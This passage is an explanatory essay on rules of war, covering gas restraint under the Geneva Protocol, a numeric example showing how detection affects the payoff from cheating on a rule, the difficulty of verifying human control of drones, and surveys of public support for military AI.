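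Governments kept another rule partly because their enemies accepted it too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, and Britain joined on condition that it could use gas if an enemy used it first. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Fear of retaliation was one reason, but their armies also disliked gas and doubted its value.

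A gas attack is hard to hide, and this made a conditional promise workable. The earlier contest shows why detection matters. With a prize of 100, a rule worth 10 and a highly decisive advantage, A gets 60 if both sides keep the rule, 75.3 if A secretly breaks it and 50 if both abandon it. Suppose A expects about ten such contests, and B abandons the rule as soon as it notices A cheating. If B notices after one contest, A gets about 525 by cheating and 600 by complying. If B needs four contests to notice, A gets about 601 by cheating, slightly more than by complying.

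It is hard to tell whether a person chose a target. A piloted drone and one that picks its own target may leave the same crater, and an army could switch a drone between the two modes with a software setting. There would sometimes be clues, such as a captured drone with no radio link. Limits on where drones may operate or what they may attack would be easier to check, because the other side can see where strikes land.

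### What the public supports

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Britain and the United States. The survey described six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with varying amounts of human control. Support fell as automation increased, and was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force.

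Most other uses met less resistance. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were the most likely to support military AI, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. None of the six uses concerned war aims or peace terms, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept AI advice on those.

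Public unease about autonomous weapons could weaken if voters believed rivals were building them. In a 2016 study of American opinion, Michael Horowitz found that people were significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they feared other countries or armed groups would do so.
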